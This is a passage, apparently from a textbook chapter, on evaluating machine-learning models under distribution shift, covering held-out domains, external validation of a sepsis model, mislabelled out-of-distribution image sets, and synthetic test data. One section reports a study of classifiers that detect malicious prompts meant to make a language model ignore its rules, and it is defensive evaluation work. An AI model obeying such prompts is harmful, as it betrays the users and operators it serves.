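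| Estimate wealth from satellite images in countries without surveys | Whole countries | Correlation with surveyed wealth in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower |
| Predict star ratings from reviews by new customers | Whole reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |

Most image datasets for out-of-distribution testing cover only one kind of shift, as Yu and colleagues note, but real uses often combine several. A tumour classifier used at new hospitals next year will have to classify slides with new stains from a later year's patients. Old slides from a new hospital would test only the change of hospital.

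### Holding out whole domains

Before holding out a domain, the team should check that none of its items also appear in another domain. In Rotated MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, each domain is a different angle of rotation, and the usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits to every angle. A model tested on a held-out angle has therefore already been trained on every test digit at other angles. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) treats this as leakage and gives each angle its own digits.

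With only a few domains, the result depends heavily on which one the team holds out. Leave-one-domain-out testing holds out each domain in turn, like cross-validation with domains as folds. With five hospitals, the five scores show both the average performance and how much it varies between hospitals. They may slightly underestimate the performance of a final model trained on all five.

### Choosing a model without the test domains

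If developers choose a model's settings by its accuracy on the test hospital, that accuracy no longer measures how well the model would do at a new hospital. Choosing by accuracy on the training hospitals often works, because models that do better on familiar data tend to do better on unfamiliar data too (a later section covers this correlation). But it can favour a model that relies on the stains those hospitals use.

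WILDS therefore has a validation set with its own shift. For the tumour task, the validation data come from a separate hospital. For the land-use task, the training images date from before 2013, the validation images from 2013 to 2015, and the test images from 2016 onwards.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied how much this choice matters for domain-generalisation algorithms, which try to learn patterns that hold in every training domain. Papers on these algorithms often didn't explain how researchers had chosen the settings. A reported gain could therefore have come from more careful tuning, or even from tuning on the test data. They compare three methods of selection:

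- **Training-domain validation.** Developers set aside part of each training domain and choose the model with the highest accuracy on those parts combined. This assumes that the new domain will resemble the old ones.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** For each candidate setting, developers leave out one training domain at a time, test on it and average the scores. They then retrain the best setting on all the training domains. This assumes that the old and new domains come from the same wider population of domains.
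- **Test-domain validation.** Developers choose by accuracy on data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle method and do not accept it as a valid benchmark. They ask researchers who use it to say so and to limit their access to the test domain.

Leave-one-domain-out validation rests on the assumption that best fits a claim about how the tumour classifier performs at new hospitals. But with three training hospitals, each trial model is trained on only two, and the settings that work best for two hospitals may not work best for three.

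Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common testing framework, and trained 45,900 networks with it. They tried every algorithm with 20 random settings per test domain and repeated the whole study three times. Their baseline was plain training, which minimises the average loss regardless of the domain each example came from.

Plain training beat the best published method on PACS, a dataset whose domains are image styles such as photographs and cartoons. Its average accuracy on the held-out style was 85.7%, against 84.5% for the published method. Part of that lead may come from using a larger network than most earlier work did. The comparison under equal conditions is better evidence. In the version published in 2021, which covers fourteen algorithms, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that none beat plain training by more than one point.

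WILDS gave a similar result with real shifts. Koh and colleagues tried three special training methods on the tumour task, and all three had lower average accuracy at the new hospital (59.5% to 68.4%) than plain training (70.3%).

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They conclude that recent special methods offer only marginal gains over plain training when all methods get the same tuning. This fits their sentiment-analysis results, where the best method beat plain training by one point (66.6% against 65.6%), but it understates the gain in diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, where the best method reached 78.2% and plain training 69.9%.

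The rankings also changed from task to task. A method that was among the best at recognising actions in kitchen videos came last on the motor data, slightly below plain training. A team therefore can't rely on a method's results on another task, and should include plain training in its own comparison.

### A fair in-distribution comparison

Suppose a wheat detector trained on European fields is 75% accurate on new pictures from those fields and 50% accurate on pictures from North America. The change of continent may not explain the whole 25-point gap, because wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded wheat heads are harder to tell apart. If a detector trained on North American fields would be only 63% accurate on new pictures from there, 12 of the 25 points come from harder pictures.

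To write this in general, let T be the distribution of the new domains in the test set. Let f_P be a model trained on the old domains, f_T a model trained on the new ones, and A_T(f) the accuracy of f on T. Then

A_P(f_P) − A_T(f_P) = [A_P(f_P) − A_T(f_T)] + [A_T(f_T) − A_T(f_P)]

The bracket A_P(f_P) − A_T(f_T) is the difference in difficulty, since each model is tested on the kind of data it trained on. The bracket A_T(f_T) − A_T(f_P) is the accuracy lost by training on the wrong domains.

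A farmer who only wants to know how well the detector will work in North America can ignore this split, because the score there is 50% either way. The split matters to a team deciding what to do about the low score, because training on North American pictures could recover about 13 points, but the other 12 would require a better detector or better pictures.

Koh and colleagues describe five ways to obtain the in-distribution score:

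| Comparison | Training data | Test data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | New domains | New domains | Needs as many labelled examples from the new domains as the original training set has |
| Mixed-to-test | Old and new domains | New domains | May give too low a score, because the model has to fit both |
| Train-to-train | Old domains | Old domains | Doesn't control for difficulty |
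| Average | All groups | All groups, averaged, to compare with the worst group | Doesn't control for difficulty |
| Random split | Random part of all domains combined | The rest | Doesn't control for difficulty |

Only test-to-test and mixed-to-test comparisons evaluate both models on the same distribution. Test-to-test is the cleaner comparison, but none of the WILDS datasets had enough labelled data from the new domains. Mixed-to-test needs less of that data because it replaces only some of the old training examples with new ones.

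Train-to-train is reasonable when there are many domains and the test domains are chosen at random. If hundreds of cameras are split at random, the test cameras should be about as difficult as the training cameras. There is no reason to expect similar difficulty when the split is between Europe and North America.

Here are the results for six of the ten datasets:

| Task | Comparison | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
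|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours at a new hospital (Camelyon17) | Train-to-train | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Animals at new cameras (iWildCam, F1 × 100) | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Wheat heads in new countries (GlobalWheat) | Mixed-to-test | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Genetic treatments in new batches of cells (RxRx1) | Mixed-to-test | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Properties of new kinds of molecule (OGB-MolPCBA, average precision) | Random split | 34.4% | 27.2% |
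| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Average | 92.2% | 56.0% (worst group) |

The wheat result is the easiest to interpret. Both models were tested on the same kind of pictures, so the 13.7-point gap comes from their training data.

The tumour result is harder to interpret because the in-distribution test patches come from the same slides as the training patches. The 22.9-point drop therefore combines the effects of the new hospital, the unfamiliar slides and any difference in difficulty between the two test sets. Scores at the new hospital also varied widely between retrained copies of the model, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

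The 56.0% for CivilComments is the lowest of 16 accuracy scores, one each for the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each of eight demographic groups. Some of the 36-point gap to the average may exist because those comments are harder to classify, and picking the lowest score exaggerates it slightly. But a training method that gives more weight to the worst-scoring group raised the score to 70.0%, so at least 14 of the 36 points were avoidable.

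All these results date from 2020–21. The models included DenseNet, an image classifier, and DistilBERT, a small language model, so the table is a poor guide to how a current model would score.

More recent experiments still find large losses from shift. Dong and colleagues trained a reference model on each test domain, which amounts to a test-to-test comparison. On the motor data, it averaged 99.9%, against 78.2% for the best method that had not seen the test domain. Under one operating condition, a model with plain training scored 42% and the reference model scored 99.8%. Since a model trained on that condition handles it easily, the low score must come from the shift.

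### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers often build a large benchmark by combining smaller datasets. A model can then learn which dataset an example came from and use that to guess the answer. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) looked for this problem in classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which are inputs meant to make a language model ignore its rules or its user's wishes. Fomin works for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents.

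He combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. His main classifier was a logistic regression on the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which are the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt. The classifier's AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and test data.

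Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which treats each dataset as a domain. He merged two closely related datasets, which left 17, then trained on 16 and tested on the other. AUROC fell to 0.912. With three other language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

A second classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using a re-encoded version of the activations, and with 89.1% accuracy using the raw activations that the main classifier used. Recognising the dataset is very useful in cross-validation because six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so for those eleven the dataset determines the correct label.

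Single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap. Among five datasets that contain a real mixture of malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when Fomin held out the whole dataset. The drop in AUROC is harder to interpret because he calculated it by pooling the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers. If some classifiers consistently give higher scores than others, pooling can lower AUROC even when each one ranks its own prompts well.

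Fomin tried seven standard fixes, including giving small datasets more weight and training the model to hide which dataset a prompt came from. Their effects on average accuracy ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 points, though he didn't tune them exhaustively. Removing the 16 activation directions that best identified the dataset lowered average accuracy the most. It raised accuracy on one dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34. Removing random directions made almost no difference, so some of the information that identifies the dataset probably also helps identify malicious prompts.

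He also deleted 14 features that seemed to work only when particular datasets were in the training data, and AUROC barely changed. He therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing can be too easy if several datasets come from similar sources. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. When he held out whole categories of malicious prompt, accuracy on one category fell from 71% to 45%, because its two datasets resemble each other and training on one had improved accuracy on the other. A team that expects new categories should hold out whole categories. Neither test measures how well the classifier would do against attackers who study it and adapt.

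### External validation of a sepsis model

In medicine, external validation means testing a finished model on patients from outside the data used to develop it. A well-known example concerns a model that Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released in 2018. It warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

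Epic's own tests at three sites gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three outside studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, for an AUROC of 0.65. Results also differed between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

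Epic released a second version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The second version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits.

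The first version's poor results elsewhere may have causes other than the change of hospital. Wong and colleagues suggest that its developers used labels that did not match the clinical definition of sepsis, and that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so this input partly gives away the answer. External validation can reveal such errors, but the score alone doesn't separate their effect from that of new patients.

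The second version's better results support a narrower claim, because each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients before the test began. The test therefore measured performance on new patients at hospitals the model had already been adjusted to, which resembles a mixed-to-test comparison. A hospital that installs the model without local adjustment can't expect the same performance.

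Even with local adjustment, an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 hides large practical differences between hospitals. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged developed sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or give its staff far more alerts.

AUROC also depends on what counts as one prediction. The AUROC of 0.82 at Michigan is for whole visits, and it fell to 0.75 when Wong and colleagues tested whether each individual score predicted sepsis within the next four hours. They also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

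### How many domains are enough?

The sepsis study was large enough to measure AUROC at each health system to within about 0.01. It is much less informative about a fifth system, because it sampled only four. Their AUROCs were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, with a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.046. If health systems vary roughly along a normal curve and these four are typical, a 95% range for the next one is

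0.87 ± 3.18 × 0.046 × √(1 + 1/4)

The 3.18 replaces the usual 1.96 because an estimate of spread from four values is very uncertain. The range is from 0.71 to the maximum of 1. More patients from the same four systems would hardly narrow it.

Passing at every test site is also weak evidence when there are few sites. The calculation behind the rule of three applies to hospitals too. If a model meets its target at all of five randomly chosen hospitals, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of all hospitals where it would fail is 45%. The limit is 14% for 20 hospitals, and 59 hospitals are needed to get it below 5%.

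With a single test hospital, as in the tumour dataset, a team can't estimate how much accuracy varies between new hospitals. Leave-one-hospital-out testing on all five would give a rough idea.

### Unfamiliar images that are actually familiar

Tests of whether a model can detect unfamiliar inputs can also fail, because the images labelled "unfamiliar" may contain things the model was trained to recognise.

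*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examines 400 random images from each of several datasets that researchers use to test out-of-distribution detectors for ImageNet classifiers. None of these images should show an object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but 59.5% of the sampled images from Places did, as did 57.0% from Species and 20.2% from ImageNet-O. For two other datasets, the figure was under 5% each.

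Some overlaps were obvious from the labels, such as the class "hayfield" in Places and the class "hay" in ImageNet. Others were visible only in the images. For example, a photograph of a flying fox (a large bat) had oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ImageNet class.

These mistakes penalise better models. Testers usually set a detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepts. A strong model recognised the oranges in the flying-fox picture with high confidence, which counted as an error, while a weaker model predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for rejecting it. On Places, even a detector that rejected every truly unfamiliar image would seem to make errors on about 57% of the test set, because 59.5% of the images are actually familiar and it would accept 95% of those.

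Removing the mislabelled images also changed the comparison between detectors. On Places, the measured error rate fell by about 20 points for one common method and 26 points for another.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test set called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves, looked up the definitions of doubtful classes, and removed any ambiguous images. To help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they viewed each image alongside a strong model's top five predictions. This may have made them more likely to notice objects that the model recognises.

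Later work has continued to use hand-checked images. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests on NINCO and on the larger ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 images. Neither set is representative, though, even with clean labels. Nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might encounter, so Bitterwolf and colleagues chose varied and difficult classes for NINCO. A detector's error rate on NINCO therefore helps to compare detectors and find their weaknesses, but it isn't an estimate of the detector's error rate in use.

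### When the new domain isn't new

A held-out domain may barely differ from the training data. If two hospitals use the same scanner, stain and laboratory, testing on one after training on the other is close to an i.i.d. test. So a small drop in accuracy could mean either that the model is robust or that the shift was tiny.

One check is to train a classifier to tell the old domain from the new one. If it does no better than guessing, the domains barely differ in the features it can detect. Doing better doesn't show that the shift matters, because a classifier might separate two hospitals by a harmless difference in image size. Fomin recommends a similar check for collections of datasets.

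When a model is pretrained on web data, a domain that is missing from a team's own training set may still have been in the pretraining data. For example, a standard benchmark might train a model on photographs and test it on sketches, but CLIP, which learned to match images with text from a huge collection of web data, has probably seen many sketches already. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raise this doubt about CLIP in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*. They also measured the distances between domains in the standard benchmarks and found that domains from the same benchmark were poorly separated.

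Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, then tested it on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset by how much its images and class names differed from ImageNet's. Accuracy tended to be lower on datasets that differed more, with a correlation of −0.76 between score and accuracy. The correlation was only −0.10 when the score used images alone, but −0.61 when it used class names alone. The lower accuracy may therefore have more to do with unfamiliar classes than with unfamiliar-looking images.

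Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget a benchmark called DomainNet, which includes sketches, paintings and clip art. The resulting model scored 45.5% on sketches, compared with 57.2% for a copy that had similar extra training but no forgetting. Its accuracy on ImageNet was also lower, at 48.8% compared with 52.0%, so the procedure did some general damage. Most of the drop on sketches is probably specific to DomainNet, but forgetting a domain only approximates never having seen it. They also propose a new training method that does well on these tests, which gives them an interest in showing that the older tests are too easy.

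Whether earlier exposure makes a test invalid depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If people will use CLIP on ordinary sketches, its training on web sketches will help there too, so a test on new sketches is fair. But the same score would be misleading evidence of how well CLIP handles images that are rare on the web, such as slides from a new type of microscope. If the test images themselves were in the pretraining data, the score may be too high for either claim.

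A team that uses a pretrained model can avoid most of this uncertainty by testing on images that were never public or that were created after the model's pretraining data was collected. For the tumour classifier, that could mean new slides from several hospitals that have never released their data. Public datasets such as Camelyon17 are less safe. They have been available for years, so the pretraining data may include them.

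## Building a synthetic test set

A synthetic test set contains examples made by altering real ones, filling in templates, running a simulator, or sampling from a generative model (one that learns a distribution and produces new examples from it). For example, a team that can't get tissue slides from a new hospital can alter the images it has, changing the colours to imitate another laboratory's stain or blurring them to imitate a cheaper scanner.

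The main advantage of a synthetic test set is that the team controls what changes. Slides from a new hospital can differ in stain, scanner and patients, so a drop in accuracy could have several causes. If the team changes only the colours of existing slides and accuracy drops, the colour change caused it. But the team has to choose a realistic change and make sure that the labels are still correct, and a mistake in either makes the score misleading.

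| Method | What it isolates | Where the correct label comes from | How the label can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting real inputs | One change in quality, such as blur | The original example | The corruption hides the object |
| Small edits and templates | One feature of meaning, such as negation | The person who writes the edit or template | The edit changes more than its writer intended |
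| Simulation | One setting of a scene, such as the weather | The simulator's record of what it placed where | The object is in the scene but not visible |
| Sampling from a generative model | One group, or a change in one variable | The generator, which produces inputs with labels | The generator has learned the wrong relationship |

### Corrupted images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of this kind. It applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, frost and pixelation, to the ImageNet validation images. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every image has 75 altered versions.

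The quantity they want to estimate is average accuracy under corruption,

E_{c∼C}[Pr(f(c(x)) = y)]

where c is a corruption and C is the distribution of corruptions in the real world. Nobody knows C, so the benchmark gives every type and severity equal weight. Its average is therefore not a forecast for any particular camera. A team that knows how often its own camera fogs up can weight the separate scores accordingly.

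Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network:

CE_c(f) = Σ_s E_{s,c}(f) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

Here E_{s,c} is the error rate for corruption c at severity s. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, this ratio was 77% for ResNet-50. On clean images, ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so its relative advantage was smaller on corrupted images.

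A model can have a low corruption error just because it is better on all images. Suppose AlexNet's error rate rises from 40% on clean images to 80% on foggy ones, and a newer model's rises from 24% to 64%. The newer model's corruption error is 80% (64/80), but fog raised both models' error rates by 40 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version that first subtracts each model's clean error. By that measure, ResNets were no more robust than AlexNet.

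A corrupted image keeps the original's label, but that label is wrong or useless if nobody can see the object any more. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of images, leaves out ImageNet-C's highest severity for this reason. Enough blur would remove the cell outlines that a pathologist needs to recognise a tumour, so a model's errors on those patches would be weak evidence of its quality.

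Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, which tests whether a model's prediction stays the same as an image changes slightly from frame to frame. The test needs no labels, but a model that gave every image the same label would get a perfect score.

They discourage training on the corruptions in the test, so the test should show how a model copes with corruptions it hasn't seen. They cite earlier work that found training on one type of blur wasn't enough to make a model robust to other types.

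### Small edits and templates

To make a contrast set, an expert takes a real test example and changes it slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes too. For example, "I expected a dull film, and I was right" is a negative review, and replacing "right" with "wrong" makes it positive. A model that relies on the word "dull" will get one of the two wrong. Testers can choose to count a set as correct only if the model gets every version right. If a model is right on 90% of sentences and its mistakes are independent, it will pass about 66% of sets of four sentences.

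The expert who made the edit labels the new sentence, because they know what the edit was meant to do. A second person should also label it without seeing the intended answer, because an edit can easily leave the meaning unclear.

CheckList is a framework for testing language software with three kinds of hand-written test:

- Simple cases have a known answer. "The food was not good" is negative.
- Invariance tests make a change that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as replacing one city with another.
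- Directional tests make a change that should move the prediction one way. Adding "I hated it" to a review should not make the prediction more positive.

Templates produce many examples with little effort. For instance, "The [dish] was not [adjective]" with 20 dishes and 15 adjectives gives 300 sentences. But these sentences form a cluster, and a model that mishandles "not" might fail all 300, so a tester learns more from new templates than from new dishes. The template's label can also be wrong for some combinations, such as "The soup was not spicy", which could be praise or a complaint.

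A model that fails on 40% of the test cases built from a template may fail on a different share of the text customers write. Testers also have to know in advance which scenarios to try, as *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) notes in an appendix.

### Simulators and generative models

A driving simulator can render the same street in sunshine, rain and fog. It places every car itself, so it can label each pixel without human help. But it may label a car that thick fog hides completely, which a person looking at the picture would not do. Rendered images can also differ from photographs in texture or sensor noise, so a model may fail on them for reasons unrelated to the weather.

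Generative models learn what examples look like from real data, so nobody has to program each detail. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, mentions researchers who edited images with diffusion models to find weaknesses in biomedical vision models. Labels for generated examples are less reliable than labels from a simulator. If someone asks a generator for a tumour patch and it produces healthy tissue, a classifier that correctly answers "no tumour" will be marked wrong.

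### 3S-Testing step by step

Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, propose a method called 3S-Testing (synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing). It mainly targets tables of data, such as medical or financial records, and works as follows:

1. Train a conditional generator on the real test set. This is a generative model that can fill in the rest of a record when some of its values are fixed. The tester doesn't need the data that the model under test was trained on.
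2. Choose what to generate. For a small group, fix the features that define it and generate as many records as the largest group has. For a shift, choose a new distribution for one or more variables and let the generator fill in the others.
3. Run the model under test on the generated records and calculate its accuracy.
4. Repeat with several generators trained from different random starting points. Their average is the estimate, and two standard deviations either side give an interval.

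In symbols, let x_c be the variables that shift and x_r the remaining ones, including the label if it isn't in x_c. The shifted distribution is

p_new(x_c, x_r) = p_new(x_c) p(x_r | x_c)

The tester directly changes only the first factor. For example, if the tester makes the patients ten years older, the generator gives each one the blood pressure, treatment and outcome typical of that age in the original data.

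To check the method, van Breugel and colleagues set aside a large collection of real records and treated a model's accuracy on it as its true accuracy. In one experiment, which used a census dataset called Adult, this reference set had 19,600 records and the test set had about 2,100. The test set seems to have included only two Black people aged 65 to 80, too few to measure accuracy for that group.

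Across five medical and financial datasets, the generated records gave better accuracy estimates for small groups than the real test records did. For groups defined by two features, such as race and age, the estimates were off by an average of 11.9 points with generated records and 20.3 points with real ones.

The figure of 20.3 points is surprisingly high. According to the appendix, the comparison left out groups with fewer than 100 records. With 100 independent records, chance alone would cause an average error of at most about four points, so something besides chance probably contributed.

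*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* also gives results for single racial groups in the Adult data. The accuracy estimates from generated records were off by 0.3 points for the largest group, which made up 86% of the data, and by about 1 point for each of the two smallest, which made up 1% each. An estimate from about 20 real records of such a small group would be off by around six points on average if the model is 85% accurate. But for the second-largest group, with 9% of the data, the estimate from generated records was off by 17.6 points, while one from the group's roughly 190 real records should be off by only about two. The reported spread for this group was only 0.3 points, so a small spread doesn't show that an estimate is accurate.

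Using several generators helps with some of this uncertainty. With five or ten, the intervals contained the true accuracy more often than intervals from resampling the real test set, and they were narrower. But all the generators learn from the same records. If those records are unusual, or the generator's design is unsuitable, all the generators can make the same mistake and the interval will still be narrow. When van Breugel and colleagues cut groups to fewer than ten records, the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, and they advise collecting more data in such cases.

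### When generated records beat a few real ones

Generated records can improve on a small group's real records, even though the generator adds no new observations, because it also learns from the other groups. If age and blood pressure predict illness in much the same way for everyone, the generator can learn that relationship from thousands of people and apply it to a group of 20.

Let p be the model's true accuracy on a group with n real records. The expected squared error of the real estimate is p(1 − p)/n. For the generated estimate, it is b² + v, where b is the generator's bias and v is the variance between repeated attempts. Generated records are better when

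b² + v < p(1 − p)/n

Suppose p is 80%, and the generated estimate has a bias of 4 points and a standard deviation of 3 points. It is then typically off by 5 points. An estimate from real records is typically off by 8.9 points with 20 records, 5 points with 64 and 2.8 points with 200. Generating more records can't reduce the bias. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) develops a theory for the case where the test set is small and the tester can't add to it.

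This method assumes that the small group resembles the others in the ways that matter. Suppose a disease has different symptoms in one ethnic group, and a diagnostic model is 90% accurate overall but only 60% accurate in that group. A generator that has learned the majority's symptoms will produce synthetic patients the model can diagnose, so the model's estimated accuracy for the group may be about 90%. Twenty real patients from the group would be much more informative, because a model with 60% accuracy has only a 0.4% chance of diagnosing 18 (90%) or more of them correctly.

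So generated records are least trustworthy when a group follows a different rule from other people, and a model trained mostly on those other people is also most likely to fail then. Van Breugel and colleagues also tested combining the generated records with the real ones, and report almost consistent benefits.

### Generated shifts

Van Breugel and colleagues next changed the distribution of one feature at a time and estimated each model's accuracy under the change. They compared 3S with two simpler methods that use only real records. One shifts the feature's values, and the other resamples the records to match the new distribution. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

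| Dataset | 3S | Moving the values | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 2.6 | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| Support (seriously ill patients) | 2.0 | 19.3 | 25.1 |
| Bank | 5.4 | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| Drug (drug use) | 5.6 | 18.5 | 20.1 |
| SEER (prostate cancer) | 2.7 | 3.3 | 20.0 |

These results depend on how the ground truth was defined. No real data with the chosen shifts was available, so the large reference set was resampled until the feature had the right distribution. This keeps the relationship between that feature and everything else fixed, as 3S assumes. The experiment therefore shows how well the generator works when the assumption holds, but real shifts may violate it.

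Two other experiments used real shifts. In one, van Breugel and colleagues trained models on American prostate cancer patients and estimated the models' accuracy on British ones. They gave 3S the distribution of up to four features among the British patients. It ranked the models correctly, and its average error was 2.3 points, compared with 25.8 for the American test set and 18.0 for resampling. The estimates were less accurate when 3S had only the age distribution, because British and American patients of the same age differed in other ways. Because the researchers balanced both datasets so that half the patients in each had died, the experiment doesn't test a difference in death rates.

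In the other, they trained models on Covid-19 patients in southern Brazil and tested them on patients in the north. Estimates of the models' performance in the north were off by an average of 4.5 points with 3S and 22.6 with the southern test set. But for a neural network, 3S was off by 17.8 points, while a method based on the network's confidence on unlabelled northern patients was off by 3.3.

### Do synthetic results carry over to real shifts?

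The best-known evidence on images is discouraging. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 synthetic and natural conditions to see whether models that handle corrupted images unusually well also do so with new photographs.

Better models tend to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues first removed the effect of ordinary accuracy. They used 78 models with standard training to fit a curve β, which predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted set from its accuracy on the original one. Effective robustness is the difference between actual and predicted accuracy:

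ρ(f) = A_T(f) − β(A_P(f))

Suppose standard models with 80% accuracy on the original images get 68% on the new ones. A model that scores 80% and 71% then has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set was only 0.24. For robustness to adversarial attacks, small changes to an image that an algorithm chooses to cause a mistake, the correlation was −0.05. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and blur, was a better predictor than the average, but training a model on those corruptions did not make it substantially more robust to new datasets.

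Models trained to resist attacks were an exception on one test of small changes between video frames, where their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points. But they were less accurate to begin with, and their accuracy on the hardest frames was still 8.5 points lower on average than that of comparable models without this training. Another exception was a method that trains on synthetically altered images, which gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on pictures of sculptures, paintings and other renditions. Taori and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests are useful in their own right, for instance in security, but can't replace tests on natural shifts.

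The models in that study date from 2020 or earlier, and later models often train on far more varied images. In *SwordBench*, only two of 19 corruptions, both forms of noise, consistently lowered accuracy across several newer models. The benchmark doesn't test whether this robustness extends to natural shifts.

More recent comparisons have had mixed results. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* cites work in which simulated scenes reproduced many of the performance trends found in real-world tests of object detectors. A simulator can therefore help show whether a detector does worse in rain than at dusk, even if the accuracy measured in simulation is wrong for both.

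*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of the same models under several kinds of shift. Each shifted test set is half shifted examples and half original ones.

| Task | Original data | Corrupted | Natural shift | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.7% | 92.1% | 92.8% | 50.1% |
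| Film reviews | 87.6% | 75.0% | 78.9% | 42.9% |
| Android malware | 99.2% | not tested | 84.5% | 57.3% |

The scores on corrupted data are fairly close to those on naturally shifted data, but this could be a coincidence, because milder or harsher corruptions would have given different scores. Scores also vary between natural shifts. The malware detector was 84.5% accurate on new apps from a different collection, but about 96% accurate on new apps from later years of the original collection. The scores on adversarial examples are far below all of these, as expected, because such examples are designed to cause errors.

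### Searching for failures

Corruptions, templates and generators can all produce a sample from a distribution that the tester has chosen. A tester can also search for inputs that make the model fail. An adversarial attack is a search of this kind. It looks for the worst result within a small budget b of changes to the input:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of Pr(f(x + δ) = y)

Here δ is the change, which can differ for each input. One successful attack proves that a failure exists, but the share of attacks that succeed doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. That share depends on the budget, the search method and how long the tester searches. If a search finds nothing, a better one might still find a failure.

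A model's resistance to attack is also weak evidence that it will avoid other failures. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, reviews studies in which better defences lowered accuracy on clean images, and others in which many defences gave no protection against common corruptions.

Searching real data causes the same problem. Zhang and colleagues studied 15 ways to choose which unlabelled inputs to pay experts to label, using budgets of 50 to 200 labels, 13 models and five kinds of shift. For classification, the best method for finding errors was distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), which picks inputs whose internal representation in the model is unlike that of the training data.

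| How to choose the inputs | Average number of errors found | Average error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 105 | 73 points |
| Most uncertain predictions (DeepGini) | 59 | 36 points |

Random sampling found far fewer errors, but its accuracy estimates were off by only about 2 points on average. On Android apps from 2018, for example, the malware detector was right 96% of the time. DSA found 120 errors in an average of 125 apps, which would suggest that the detector was almost always wrong. Random sampling found about three errors, and its accuracy estimate was off by 1.7 points. The differences between methods were similar under most kinds of shift.

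Four of the methods were designed to estimate accuracy, but none beat random sampling on average. One of them, which uses adaptive sampling, was off by 23 points on classification tasks. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues calculated accuracy directly from the selected inputs. If a tester knows how likely each input was to be selected, the same weighting that corrects for oversampled rare cases can correct the resulting bias. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* describes a related approach, active testing, which chooses inputs to label while keeping the estimate unbiased.

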